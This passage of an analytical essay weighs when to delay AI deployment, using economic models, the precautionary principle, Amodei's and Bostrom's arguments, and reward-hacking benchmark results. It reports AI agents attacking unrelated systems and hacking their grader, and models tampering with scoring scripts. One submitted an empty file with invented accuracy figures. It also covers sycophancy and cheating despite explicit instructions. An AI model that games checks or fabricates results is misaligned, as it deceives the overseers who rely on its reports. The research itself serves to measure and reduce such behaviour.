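N and O are what the sector would produce with the new and old technologies, and g_N and g_O are the growth rates of those amounts. On the right, μ is the current probability that the technology is the harmful kind, λ is the rate at which a harmful technology reveals itself, and η is the probability of being stuck. The bracket contains the old output that a stuck sector can no longer go back to and the damage it suffers in excess of the new output. δ is the damage as a multiple of new output, and ρ is society's discount rate. The sector should switch once the extra output today exceeds the expected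 loss from a disaster striking today.

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with an example in which the probability of disaster starts at 20%. If the technology is harmful, this takes 20 years on average to become apparent. Half the sectors using it can't switch back, and the damage is between one and five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2% a year, and the discount rate is 4%. As long as no disaster occurs, their formula gives the following path.

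| Years | Probability that the technology is harmful | Sectors using it, if it improves 2.6% a year | Sectors using it, if it improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1.2% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption is gradual because sectors differ in how much damage they could suffer, and the safest should go first. It is also convex, meaning it starts slowly and then accelerates. The expected loss in a sector is proportional to μ. When μ halves, roughly twice as much potential damage becomes tolerable, and each further halving allows adoption in a larger group of sectors than the one before.

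In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, except during an initial period. This is partly because they assume that damage grows with capability, since a better tool for producing disinformation produces better disinformation. Faster growth also makes the distant future more important. At 2.6% growth, a permanent stream of damage counts for about 71 times its present annual amount, and at 3.8% it counts for 500 times. Future benefits become more important too, but society still gets nearly all of them if it starts a little late, while a sector stuck with the damage never escapes it.

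Some of this comes from choosing a growth rate (3.8%) very close to the discount rate (4%). A small change in either makes an enormous difference, and the model breaks down if they are equal. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that damage in a stuck sector lasts forever and keeps growing. Acemoglu and Lensman's main case assumes that the damage is at least as large as the benefits in every sector. They acknowledge that faster growth can favour faster adoption if this isn't so.

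The timetable also depends on how soon the danger becomes apparent. If a harmful technology could be recognized as harmful after 2 years on average instead of 20, the formula would allow full adoption in under 12 years at the lower growth rate. But the model counts every year without visible harm as evidence of safety, which would be a mistake if the danger appears only once systems reach a certain level of ability.

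Mostly for simplicity, Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. They note that early adoption might speed up learning or increase the risk. The economist Joshua Gans has since argued that learning through use can favour adopting sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman add that faster adoption might also be right if people could prevent misuse directly.

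### Taxes and sector rules

Private firms in the model adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt in the wrong order, with some of the most dangerous uses among the first. For example, a social media platform might profit from AI-generated disinformation that is disastrous for democracy.

A tax on using the new technology can correct both problems if the government sets it separately for each sector. The right tax equals the expected damage that firms in the sector would impose on everyone else, so it is higher where a sector is more likely to get stuck with the technology. The tax changes over time because the possible damage grows while the probability of disaster falls. It eventually shrinks to zero only if society learns faster than the technology improves.

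A government may not know enough to set a different tax for each sector. A single tax for all sectors delays adoption but can't change the order in which sectors adopt the technology, so it gives the best result only if the sectors that are most dangerous to society are also the most dangerous to their own firms. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore consider a "regulatory sandbox", in which sectors with low potential damage can use the technology freely and the government bans it in the others until a set date. They prove that, in their model, some sandbox is always better than no regulation if firms ignore part of the damage in every sector. Combining the sandbox with a general tax is usually better still.

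That proposal seems more practical than a general delay. A regulator would have to judge which uses would be hardest to reverse and most harmful, which is difficult but doesn't require estimating the whole technology's risk. The proposal offers much less protection against dangers from the model itself, such as a system that escapes its developer's control, because banning the system in hospitals wouldn't stop it from escaping elsewhere.

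### The precautionary principle

Lawyers have a more familiar rule for acting before the evidence is in, the precautionary principle. Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* traces its first international recognition to the UN's World Charter for Nature in 1982, which suggested that where people don't fully understand the possible harms of activities, "the activities should not proceed". The Rio Declaration's version, from 1992, is much weaker. It says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it.

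Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, accepts the Rio version of the precautionary principle as sensible but objects to stronger versions in *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002). If a rule forbids any course that might do serious harm, it forbids every course, including regulation and doing nothing. Under such a rule, Anthropic could neither have released Claude Mythos, which might have helped attackers, nor withheld it, which would have hindered defenders. People who find the rule clear are usually considering only one of the risks.

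Sunstein responded to the problem by restricting the principle. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he proposed an Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle: when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. Regulators would then weigh the option's value against what they give up for it, instead of prohibiting the action outright. In the two-period example, buying the option means giving up the 2 that the developer would have gained in the first period, and it saves an expected 6 in the second. If the first period's benefits were worth 10 on average instead of 2, the same option would not be worth buying.

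The restricted principle still needs a definition of irreversible harm. In *Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2010) points out that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in one direction. He distinguishes two more useful meanings: the loss of flexibility, which option value measures, and the loss of something unique, such as a species, which neither money nor a substitute can make up for. A developer that publishes a model's weights loses flexibility even if nobody misuses them. If someone uses the model to kill people, the deaths are irreversible in the second sense, and calculations that put all gains and losses on a single scale may not capture what is wrong with them.

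Sunstein proposed a separate Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle for the worst cases, partly because people tend to underestimate the expected harm from a catastrophe, and partly because regulators sometimes can't assign probabilities. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies a version of this principle to AI, arguing that a possible existential catastrophe justifies regulation even without conclusive evidence that the threat is real.

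The argument for waiting doesn't help much if both acting and waiting are irreversible. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where a government may spend money it can't recover if it acts early, or allow warming it can't undo if it waits. Both choices then have option value, and someone has to estimate which has more.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had long rejected calls to slow AI development. In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that two things had changed his mind.

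The first was speed. He said AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build its successors. He warned that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the resulting systems.

The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, without being asked to. They sacrificed themselves to help the group succeed and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the whole internet and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in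 damage.

He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Each leading developer gives outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, ongoing access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
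- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because competitors can't legally make every kind of agreement.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other is complying.

Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders to confirm that they had done so. He didn't propose to halt training. In a second essay from November he still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but he asked for legislation including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

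Amodei applies the logic of waiting earlier than the economists do. They ask when to start using a technology that already exists or is improving by itself. He wants to slow the improvement, arguing that developers can't easily take back a dangerous capability once they have created it and others have copied it.

When an open letter called for a pause in 2023, he had thought it made little sense because it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. The models available then couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of much deception or hacking. Studying them to learn about the alignment of powerful systems would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Today's models, he wrote, offer an almost endless supply of insight into what goes wrong and how to prevent it. He thought that even an extra year or two, used for alignment research,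 could greatly reduce the risk.

In terms of the two-period example, Amodei is saying that waiting would have been worth about 2 in 2023 and is worth closer to 8 now. If only a limited amount of delay is possible, this is a good reason to save most of it for when developers can learn the most from it. It is a weaker reason to think that a pause in 2023 would have been useless. Amodei says that slowing down now would give the public more time to deliberate about how to use AI, and legislators could have used extra time in 2023 for the same purpose.

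The claim that a year or two would make a large difference is also disputed. Writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argued in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The group wants developers to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international agreement. It accepts that the United States might have to resume research if China refused to agree, but only as fast as it needed to keep its lead.

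Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. He questioned whether the industry should regulate itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it now wanted to slow. These points are a reason for someone other than Anthropic to decide how long to wait, but they have no bearing on whether people would learn enough by waiting to justify the delay.

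## The view that delay also loses what cannot be recovered

Waiting can do permanent harm too. People who die during a delay can't benefit from a cure that arrives after it, and a country that gives up a technological lead may never get it back. Opponents of delay think advocates of caution count the irreversible losses from deployment but forget the ones from waiting.

Even Amodei, who wants to slow down, takes this view seriously. In his September essay, he wrote that his father died of a disease a few years before doctors could cure it, and that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years.

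### Surgery rather than Russian roulette

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that humanity is more like a patient with severe heart disease considering a risky operation than like someone invited to play Russian roulette, who is safe if he declines. Without the operation, the patient has a small chance of dying each day. The operation might kill him at once, but if it succeeds, he gains many healthier years. He could wait for a better surgeon, but he might die first.

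Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. He leaves future generations for later work and says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, medicine stops ageing and everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or when x is below about 97%.

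That threshold depends mostly on the assumption about ageing. If success raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the threshold would be 33%. Both figures apply only if the alternative is never to launch, so they don't show that anyone should accept such risks if waiting would reduce them.

### How long to wait

Bostrom's next model allows for waiting while safety research reduces the risk. The delay that gives people now alive the most expected years of life is

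best delay = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, and r is the rate at which research reduces that chance. The annual death rate is m₀ = 1/40 before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, launching at once is best. These results come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

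| Yearly fall in the risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

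Suppose the risk is 20% and research removes a tenth of it each year. The first year of waiting lowers the risk by 2 percentage points. But 2.5% of people die during that year, and four fifths of them, or about 2% of everyone, would have survived a launch. The gain and the loss roughly cancel, so the best delay is only eight months. Long delays make sense only if the risk is high and research reduces it at a moderate pace, because waiting achieves little if research is very slow, and very fast research soon removes most of the risk.

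Bostrom adds to the basic model a preference for benefits that come sooner, a better quality of life after the launch, and some aversion to risk. He finds that none of these overturns the basic pattern, though some individual results change a lot. With an initial risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, the best delay is zero in the basic model, 29 years if people discount the future at 3% a year, and 4.4 years with all three additions.

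The best launch date also differs between people. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should generally prefer an earlier launch than the young and comfortable. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off shortens the best delay. But Häggström, who was 58 when he wrote *Full speed ahead*, fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, and calls accelerating AI under present circumstances "abhorrent".

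### Where Bostrom would put a pause

Bostrom then divides the wait into the time before AGI exists and a deliberate pause between building it and deploying it widely. He expects safety research to speed up sharply at the start of the pause, because researchers can study the actual system and use it in their work. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly after that.

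In one scenario, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 10% a year until then. The best pause is 3.6 months if the risk today is 20%, 1.3 years if it is 50%, and 3 years if it is 80%. If the decision-maker could also speed up development, the best plan at a risk of 20% would be to skip the five years and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

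Pauses of 3.6 months and 1.3 years recur throughout his results because he assumes that progress slows down at those points, so the lengths mostly reflect his assumptions. His more general point, that a month of research is most valuable when researchers have the real system to study, is more convincing. It resembles Amodei's reason for slowing down now instead of in 2023.

However, Bostrom's plan requires developers to hold a finished AGI securely while they study it. In his models, the risk of catastrophic failure comes at launch, although he also considers a version in which ordinary death rates rise beforehand. If the system could escape during testing, or a thief could copy it, much of the danger would come before the pause had done any good. Anyone who thinks this is likely has a reason to favor slowing down earlier.

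Bostrom also models safety tests that let the decision-maker launch early after good results and wait longer after bad ones. In the five-year scenario, with the initial risk unknown, tests lengthen the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and reduce the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another scenario, they shorten the average pause by about two years and slightly raise the risk. This is the option value described in the previous section, except that here each year of waiting also loses lives.

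### A break-even calculation

A simpler calculation doesn't need 1,400-year lives. The UN projects about 63.6 million deaths in 2026, according to StatisticsTimes' *World death and birth rate* (2026), and Our World in Data (2023) gives a world population of around 8.2 billion for 2025. Suppose an AI system would prevent a fraction f of deaths each year. Delaying it by one year then costs 63.6f million lives. If the delay reduces the chance that AI kills everyone by d, it saves an average of 8,200d million lives. It therefore saves more lives than it costs if

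d > 63.6f/8,200 ≈ 0.0078f

or about 0.78f percentage points. If the system would prevent a tenth of all deaths, for example, a year's delay must reduce the risk of extinction by 0.078 points, or about one chance in 1,300.

Whether research can achieve that depends on the size of the initial risk. If the risk is 10% and a year of research removes a tenth of it, the risk falls by 1 percentage point, and the delay is worthwhile even if the system would have prevented every death in the world. If the risk is 2%, the same proportional reduction is 0.2 points, and the delay is worthwhile only if f is below about a quarter. If the delay doesn't make AI any safer, its only effect is that more people die.

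The threshold also depends on what people count.

| What counts | Reduction in extinction risk needed to justify a year's delay |
|---|---|
| Lives of people now alive | 0.78f points |
| Years of life, if preventing a death adds 10 years and extinction takes 40 from each person | 0.19f points |
| Lives, including everyone born in the next thousand years | 0.045f points |

Counting years of life lost usually favours waiting, because most people who die in a given year are old, while extinction would also kill the young. The table's figure of 10 years is only an illustration. But if AI stopped ageing, someone who died during the delay would lose as many future years as someone killed by AI, so the threshold would return to about 0.78f.

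The last row assumes that births continue at the current rate of about 132.5 million a year. Counting those people lowers the threshold by a factor of 17, and a longer future would lower it further. Bostrom acknowledges that if future people count, even very long delays can in theory be best, as he argued in 2003.

But future people also face dangers that AI might reduce. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that delaying superintelligence tends to lower the total risk of existential catastrophe if AI risk is large compared with all other risks combined, and to raise it if AI risk is small. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) finds that accepting a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. It adds that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept a higher risk, which is worrying if they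 are the ones who decide.

Bostrom's shorter delays are too short because his models have 2.5% of people dying each year, the constant rate that gives an average of 40 more years of life. In reality about 0.78% of people die each year, since deaths are concentrated in old age. With 0.78% in his formula, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year is about 11 years instead of eight months. Eleven years is somewhat too long, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. The correction is smaller if research is faster. If the risk halves every year, the best delay rises from 2.6 years to 4.3. Launching immediately is still best if the risk is 5% and falls by a tenth each year.

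### Losing the lead

The day after Amodei published his essay, a reporter asked President Donald Trump whether the AI industry should slow down. Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", and he said that winning would help to deal with the risks (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Two days later, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States would lose its edge under a moratorium, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that cites Reuters.

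Amodei accepts part of this argument. He rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

A slowdown by the leading developer can increase the total risk if it lets a more careless rival finish first. Suppose the leader's system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if the leader rushes and a 5% chance if the leader takes an extra year, while the rival's system has a 20% chance. If the leader rushes, the rival has a 10% chance of finishing first, so the total risk is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 20% = 11%. If the leader slows down and the rival's chance of finishing first becomes q, the total risk is 5% + 15% × q. Slowing down is safer only if q is below 40%.

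Careful leaders can therefore give up some of their lead in this example, but not all of it. The example leaves out a separate fear, that a rival government would use an AI that works properly to dominate others. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* quotes Amodei's warning that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous for the world, and reports that Beijing dismissed the calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering". Bostrom lists this sort of reaction among the ways a campaign for a pause can backfire, since the campaign may draw attention to AI's strategic importance and intensify the competition.

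A developer's lead may also be too short to be much use. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a developer that wants to keep risk below a ceiling and resume work before it loses its lead. In the paper's scenario, even if the developer paused immediately, it would need 35.5 months of safety research to meet the ceiling, but its lead allows only 12. This is a good argument against relying on one developer to pause alone, and also an argument for an agreement that would give everyone more time.

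Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, disputes how much the United States would lose by slowing down. He assumes that slowing down is good for safety, and defines pacing as running AI research below full speed while continuing to deploy AI. He estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and argues that this matters more than its research lead of a few months. A leading US company with 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese one might do research 1.9 times as fast, so it could use some of that power for safety and still keep up. Parrack also argues that the research lead is "functionally illusory" if other countries can steal the models, and that slowing down would give companies time to secure them.

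Parrack's argument is reassuring only if the advantage in computing power lasts. He considers what would happen if export controls failed, or if China pooled its computers and the United States couldn't.

### Which benefits a delay postpones

Supporters of waiting reply that a delay postpones most of AI's benefits, whereas extinction ends them. The break-even calculation already accounts for this. Even if AI could prevent every death, a year's delay would result in less than 1% as many deaths as extinction, and the survivors would still get the cures. But the loss grows with each further year, and under the same assumption a ten-year delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction by nearly 8 percentage points to break even.

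A temporary pause might also become permanent. Bostrom suggests that if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they may prefer to wait a few more decades, and by then a new group with the same preference will have replaced them. He thinks competition would usually prevent this, but that the danger is greater if one developer or an international body controls the timing.

Many benefits may not need superintelligence. The fraction f should include only the deaths that the disputed system would prevent and weaker systems would not. If weaker systems could prevent three quarters of the deaths that the disputed system would, f would be a quarter as large, and so would the reduction in risk needed to justify a delay. Neither Amodei nor Parrack proposes to withdraw the AI that people already use.

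Bostrom's own results support this reply. In a scenario where AGI is available now and carries an 80% risk, the best pause is 6.3 years. That pause rises to 18 years if death rates fall to their post-superintelligence level as soon as AGI exists, before anyone deploys it fully. Bostrom doubts that death rates would fall so quickly, because new treatments must go through clinical trials and then reach patients around the world.

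Trials would presumably slow down a superintelligence's treatments too, but his models lower everyone's death rate on the day of the launch. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which models a one-year pause in all of science, includes such a lag. Nobody's chance of survival changes until the pause affects medical practice, and people born after that live their whole lives with medicine that is less than a year behind. A delay still causes deaths in such a model, but not among people who would have died before the treatments reached them even without the delay.

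## Whether AI systems that understand instructions still exploit faulty goals

Current language models rarely follow the words of a request and miss its point, as the helper does in the stories about wishes. If you ask one how to get your mother out of a burning building, it will tell you to call the fire brigade, because it can tell that you want her alive and unhurt. If models have largely solved the problem of saying what we want, the case for perfecting a goal before a system starts is much weaker. But a system that knows what people mean may still do something else if that earns a higher score.

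### Barnett's argument and the reply

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023; not the Barnett who wrote with Gillen) wrote that researchers at MIRI should probably consider alignment easier than they once did. He accepted that they had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values, but argued that they had also expected trouble with a separate task, value identification, which means producing an explicit function that rates how good an outcome is about as reliably as an ordinary person would. A developer could, in principle, use such a function as an optimiser's objective.

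He cited as evidence a 2017 talk in which MIRI's Nate Soares called Disney's version of "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI. Soares said the broom's objective leaves out other things Mickey Mouse cares about.

Barnett thought GPT-4 was on its way to solving that problem. Understanding alone would not be enough, because a system could understand human values but lie about them or stay silent. But GPT-4 generally gives reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually does what its users intend. He expected that people would soon be able to ask a successor whether an outcome was good and use its answer as the missing function. He did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values. A system can fail to do what you want because your instructions don't capture it, or because the system isn't motivated to follow them, and Barnett's evidence mainly concerns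 the first kind of failure.

A year later, Barnett restated the point more simply. He wrote that around 2015, many people expected developers to give an AI a specific goal, which it would then pursue to the letter. Language models usually do what the user meant, so that fear does not fit them well. Barnett also quotes Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted such good language abilities so early.

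The standard reply is that knowing what someone wants is different from pursuing it. MIRI's 2017 research agenda, which Barnett quotes, compares AI training with evolution. People know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but they still use contraception. An AI could likewise know what its developers were trying to reward and still pursue whatever its training had actually instilled. Yudkowsky's later note on his wish story makes the same distinction. On this view, the complexity of human values is still a problem because it gives developers more to instil correctly.

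The reply is correct about GPT-4's answers, since a model can answer an ethics question well without being motivated to act on the answer. But Barnett's evidence also includes GPT-4's behaviour. Someone who thinks a model behaves well without caring about the right things needs a reason to expect its behaviour to change.

Barnett's function also has a weakness, because one model's verdicts become a proxy when a developer uses them as another system's objective. The verdicts may match human judgment on ordinary outcomes but be wrong about strange ones, and a strong optimiser will find those strange outcomes for the same reason it exploits any incomplete goal. Judging about as well as a person is a sensible standard for ordinary cases, but it is a much weaker guarantee when a system searches millions of options for the one the judge overrates.

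### How a goal gets into a language model

Developers specify a language model's goals indirectly, through training. They first train it to predict text, which teaches it most of what it knows about what people mean, and then train it further to behave as they want. The further training draws on written principles, human ratings and automatically scored tasks, each of which introduces a proxy for what the developers want.

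Written principles describe good behaviour in ordinary language, and their wording is a proxy for the intention behind it. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, for example, asks it to behave consistently whether or not it thinks someone is testing it. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.5* quotes Anthropic's account of a customer-service test in which the model found an indirect way to make a change that the stated policy ruled out. Once the policy stated that it was meant to prevent the change by any route, the model stopped using the loophole. This supports Barnett, because a sentence of plain English fixed the problem, but it also counts slightly against him, because the model had not inferred the intent from the original policy. Anthropic praised the solution as creative but noted that in other contexts a clever path around a constraint could count as reward hacking.

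To train a model on human ratings, developers have people compare its answers and say which they prefer. They usually train a second model to predict those preferences, then train the main model to score well with it. The main model therefore learns to earn predicted approval, which is a proxy for people's actual approval, itself a proxy for quality. Because people often like to hear that they are right, this can teach the model to agree with them against the evidence. This fault is called sycophancy, and OpenAI's GPT-4o is a well-known example. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) note in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, that sycophancy varies with the preference data and the training setup.

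Automatic scoring is common for programming and mathematics. For programming, a script runs tests on the model's code and rewards the model if they pass. Passing the tests is a proxy for working software, so a model that writes the expected outputs directly into its program can earn the same reward as one that solves the problem.

A model's grasp of language does not improve that script, which checks exactly what its author wrote down. Wiener's literal-minded helper therefore still exists in AI development, as the script that grades the model. Even if a model understands what a test's author wanted, training will still strengthen whatever behaviour passes.

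### Why training may not instil the stated objective

Even a perfect score would not guarantee a model that pursues it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* uses the name "Objective Satisfaction Assumption" for the common belief that training produces a model which satisfies its objective as well as possible. The paper divides the shortfall into three parts:

shortfall = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

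Approximation error exists because a network of limited size can't represent the best possible behaviour exactly. Estimation error exists because developers train a model on a sample of situations and then use it in others. Optimisation error exists because training stops before it finds the network's best settings. None of these errors can be negative, so the assumption holds only if all three are zero, and in practice none is.

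Estimation error matters most for this dispute because it changes which behaviour training favours. In the paper's example, an image model trained to recognise insects in natural photographs may come to rely on the foliage behind them, and then fail on an insect against an unusual background. A language model could similarly learn either "do what the user wants" or "make the checks pass", since both earn the same reward wherever the checks are good.

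A mismatch between the training objective and what a model learns can work in the developer's favour. A model may train on tests that are easy to cheat and still learn to write honest code, especially if it seldom comes across the cheat. A model can also fall short of an objective without pursuing a different one, as when an image model mislabels one photograph in a hundred. The paper's argument therefore establishes that a mismatch exists, but researchers still have to measure how large it is and what the model does instead.

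### Exploits in realistic computer work

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step jobs such as processing data, searching server logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing damaged records. Each model had a command line, Python and 15 minutes. The models could solve the jobs honestly or take shortcuts, such as finding the answer in a stray metadata file or reading the script that would check their work. The instructions were to complete the task, with no mention of cheating or monitoring.

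Thaman then used fixed rules to search the record of each run for six kinds of exploit, including tampering with the scoring code and faking the results of earlier steps. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand and agreed with 47 of the flags. A check of 50 unflagged runs found no missed exploits.

Every task step also had a harder variant, with more data, tighter limits or extra hidden checks, but the same opportunities to cheat.

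| Model | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| OpenAI o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Runs were expensive, so the samples were small. The observed rates of zero are compatible with true rates of up to 1.3%, and the rise for either Claude 4.5 model could be due to chance. But the rate rose for all 13 models, which is hard to attribute to chance. A typical honest solution took 12 actions on standard tasks and 23 on hard ones. Thaman concludes that models turn to exploits when honest work becomes sufficiently more complicated than the shortcut.

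Comparing the two DeepSeek models comes closest to an experiment on the effect of training. They share an architecture and initial training on text, but DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's exploit rate was 23 times V3's, and was higher in all four task families. Thaman calls this an observational comparison because the models differ in all of their later training, not just in the use of reinforcement learning.

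Similar differences appear at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between models that Thaman classes as mainly reinforcement-trained reasoners and those with a broader mix of training. But the Claude 4.5 models also had some reinforcement learning, and they hardly cheated on the standard tasks. It seems that automatic scoring encourages cheating but other training can largely suppress it, at least when the tasks are easy.

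Two of the runs show that the word "exploit" covers both shortcuts that many employers would welcome and fabricated results that no employer would want. In one, o3 had to find certain records in a large log file. It looked around the folder, found an index that already listed them, and copied the correct answer in two steps instead of about eight. In the other, R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a statistical model. It read the checking script, noticed that the script never opened the model file, submitted an empty file and invented plausible accuracy figures. In its reasoning it described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints". R1-Zero could do this only because it understood exactly what the script would check.

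Among models that show their reasoning, 72% of exploit episodes included an explicit justification, often that the exploit was a sensible way to save effort. Someone on Barnett's side could take this as evidence that the models hadn't realised anyone would object, while his critics could say that the models knew and made excuses. The written reasoning isn't enough to settle which reading is right, because it doesn't always reflect how a model reached its decision.

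Thaman also tried making the environment harder to exploit by adding stricter checks, protecting the scoring files and limiting access to irrelevant files. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, with no significant loss of successful work. This result is very useful to developers, but it is weak evidence about what the models were trying to do, because such restrictions can block exploits without making a model less inclined to attempt them.

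### Telling a model not to cheat

If exploits come from misunderstanding, a clear prohibition should end them. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, ran a version of that test. They took 21 text games and gave the player access to a simulated set of files in which they had planted ways to cheat:

- a hidden file with the solution
- a bug in the game's code that the player could exploit
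- a file revealing the opponent's instructions
- a file that let the player insert text into what the opponent reads

Because the researchers had planted the exploits, a program could detect their use with certainty, and nobody had to interpret a long record afterwards.

Five models attempted three puzzles under different instructions. Some prompts gave only the rules of the game, some told the model to follow them, and some forbade hacking and unintended behaviour. Exploit rates fell with each stricter instruction but did not reach zero. Warning models that they would be punished or replaced if they lost made little difference, though the Claude and Gemini models cheated less under that pressure.

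The remaining cheating is the best evidence here that understanding instructions doesn't solve the problem, since these models had been told plainly what the researchers wanted. The rates under ordinary prompts are harder to interpret. A player given file tools along with a game might reasonably think that looking through the files is part of the game, and merely reading the hidden solution counted as an exploit.

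Roth and colleagues then tested 12 models on all 21 games. On average, a model cheated in 17.2% of its three-game sessions, but individual models' results varied greatly with the kind of exploit.

| Model | Read hidden solution | Exploited bug | Read opponent's instructions | Altered opponent's input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
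| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60.0% | 5.7% |

A tester who planted only hidden solutions would have judged GPT-5.4 completely honest. Small differences mean little, though, because the figures for bugs come from only 25 sessions per model, and the gap between 28% and 36% is two sessions.

In another experiment, three models played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier ones. They often needed several games to discover the exploit, but a model that had used it once almost always used it again. A short test could therefore miss behaviour that becomes routine in a long session.

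### Models from 2026

Many of the models in these studies are now well behind the best current ones. More recent results suggest that developers have reduced exploitation considerably and that the remaining cases are harder to measure.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, reports on the model's abilities and safety tests. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of that card, gives results with and without an instruction not to hack, for tasks that no model could complete honestly.

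| Model | Impossible coding tasks | With the instruction | Impossible computer-use tasks | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% | 13.3% | 3.8% |

Mythos Preview, the newer model, cheated less than Opus 4.6 and responded better to the instruction not to cheat. Opus 4.6 cheated slightly more on the computer-use tasks when given that instruction. Mythos Preview still cheated on a fifth of the impossible coding tasks after being told not to, though it could surely understand the instruction.

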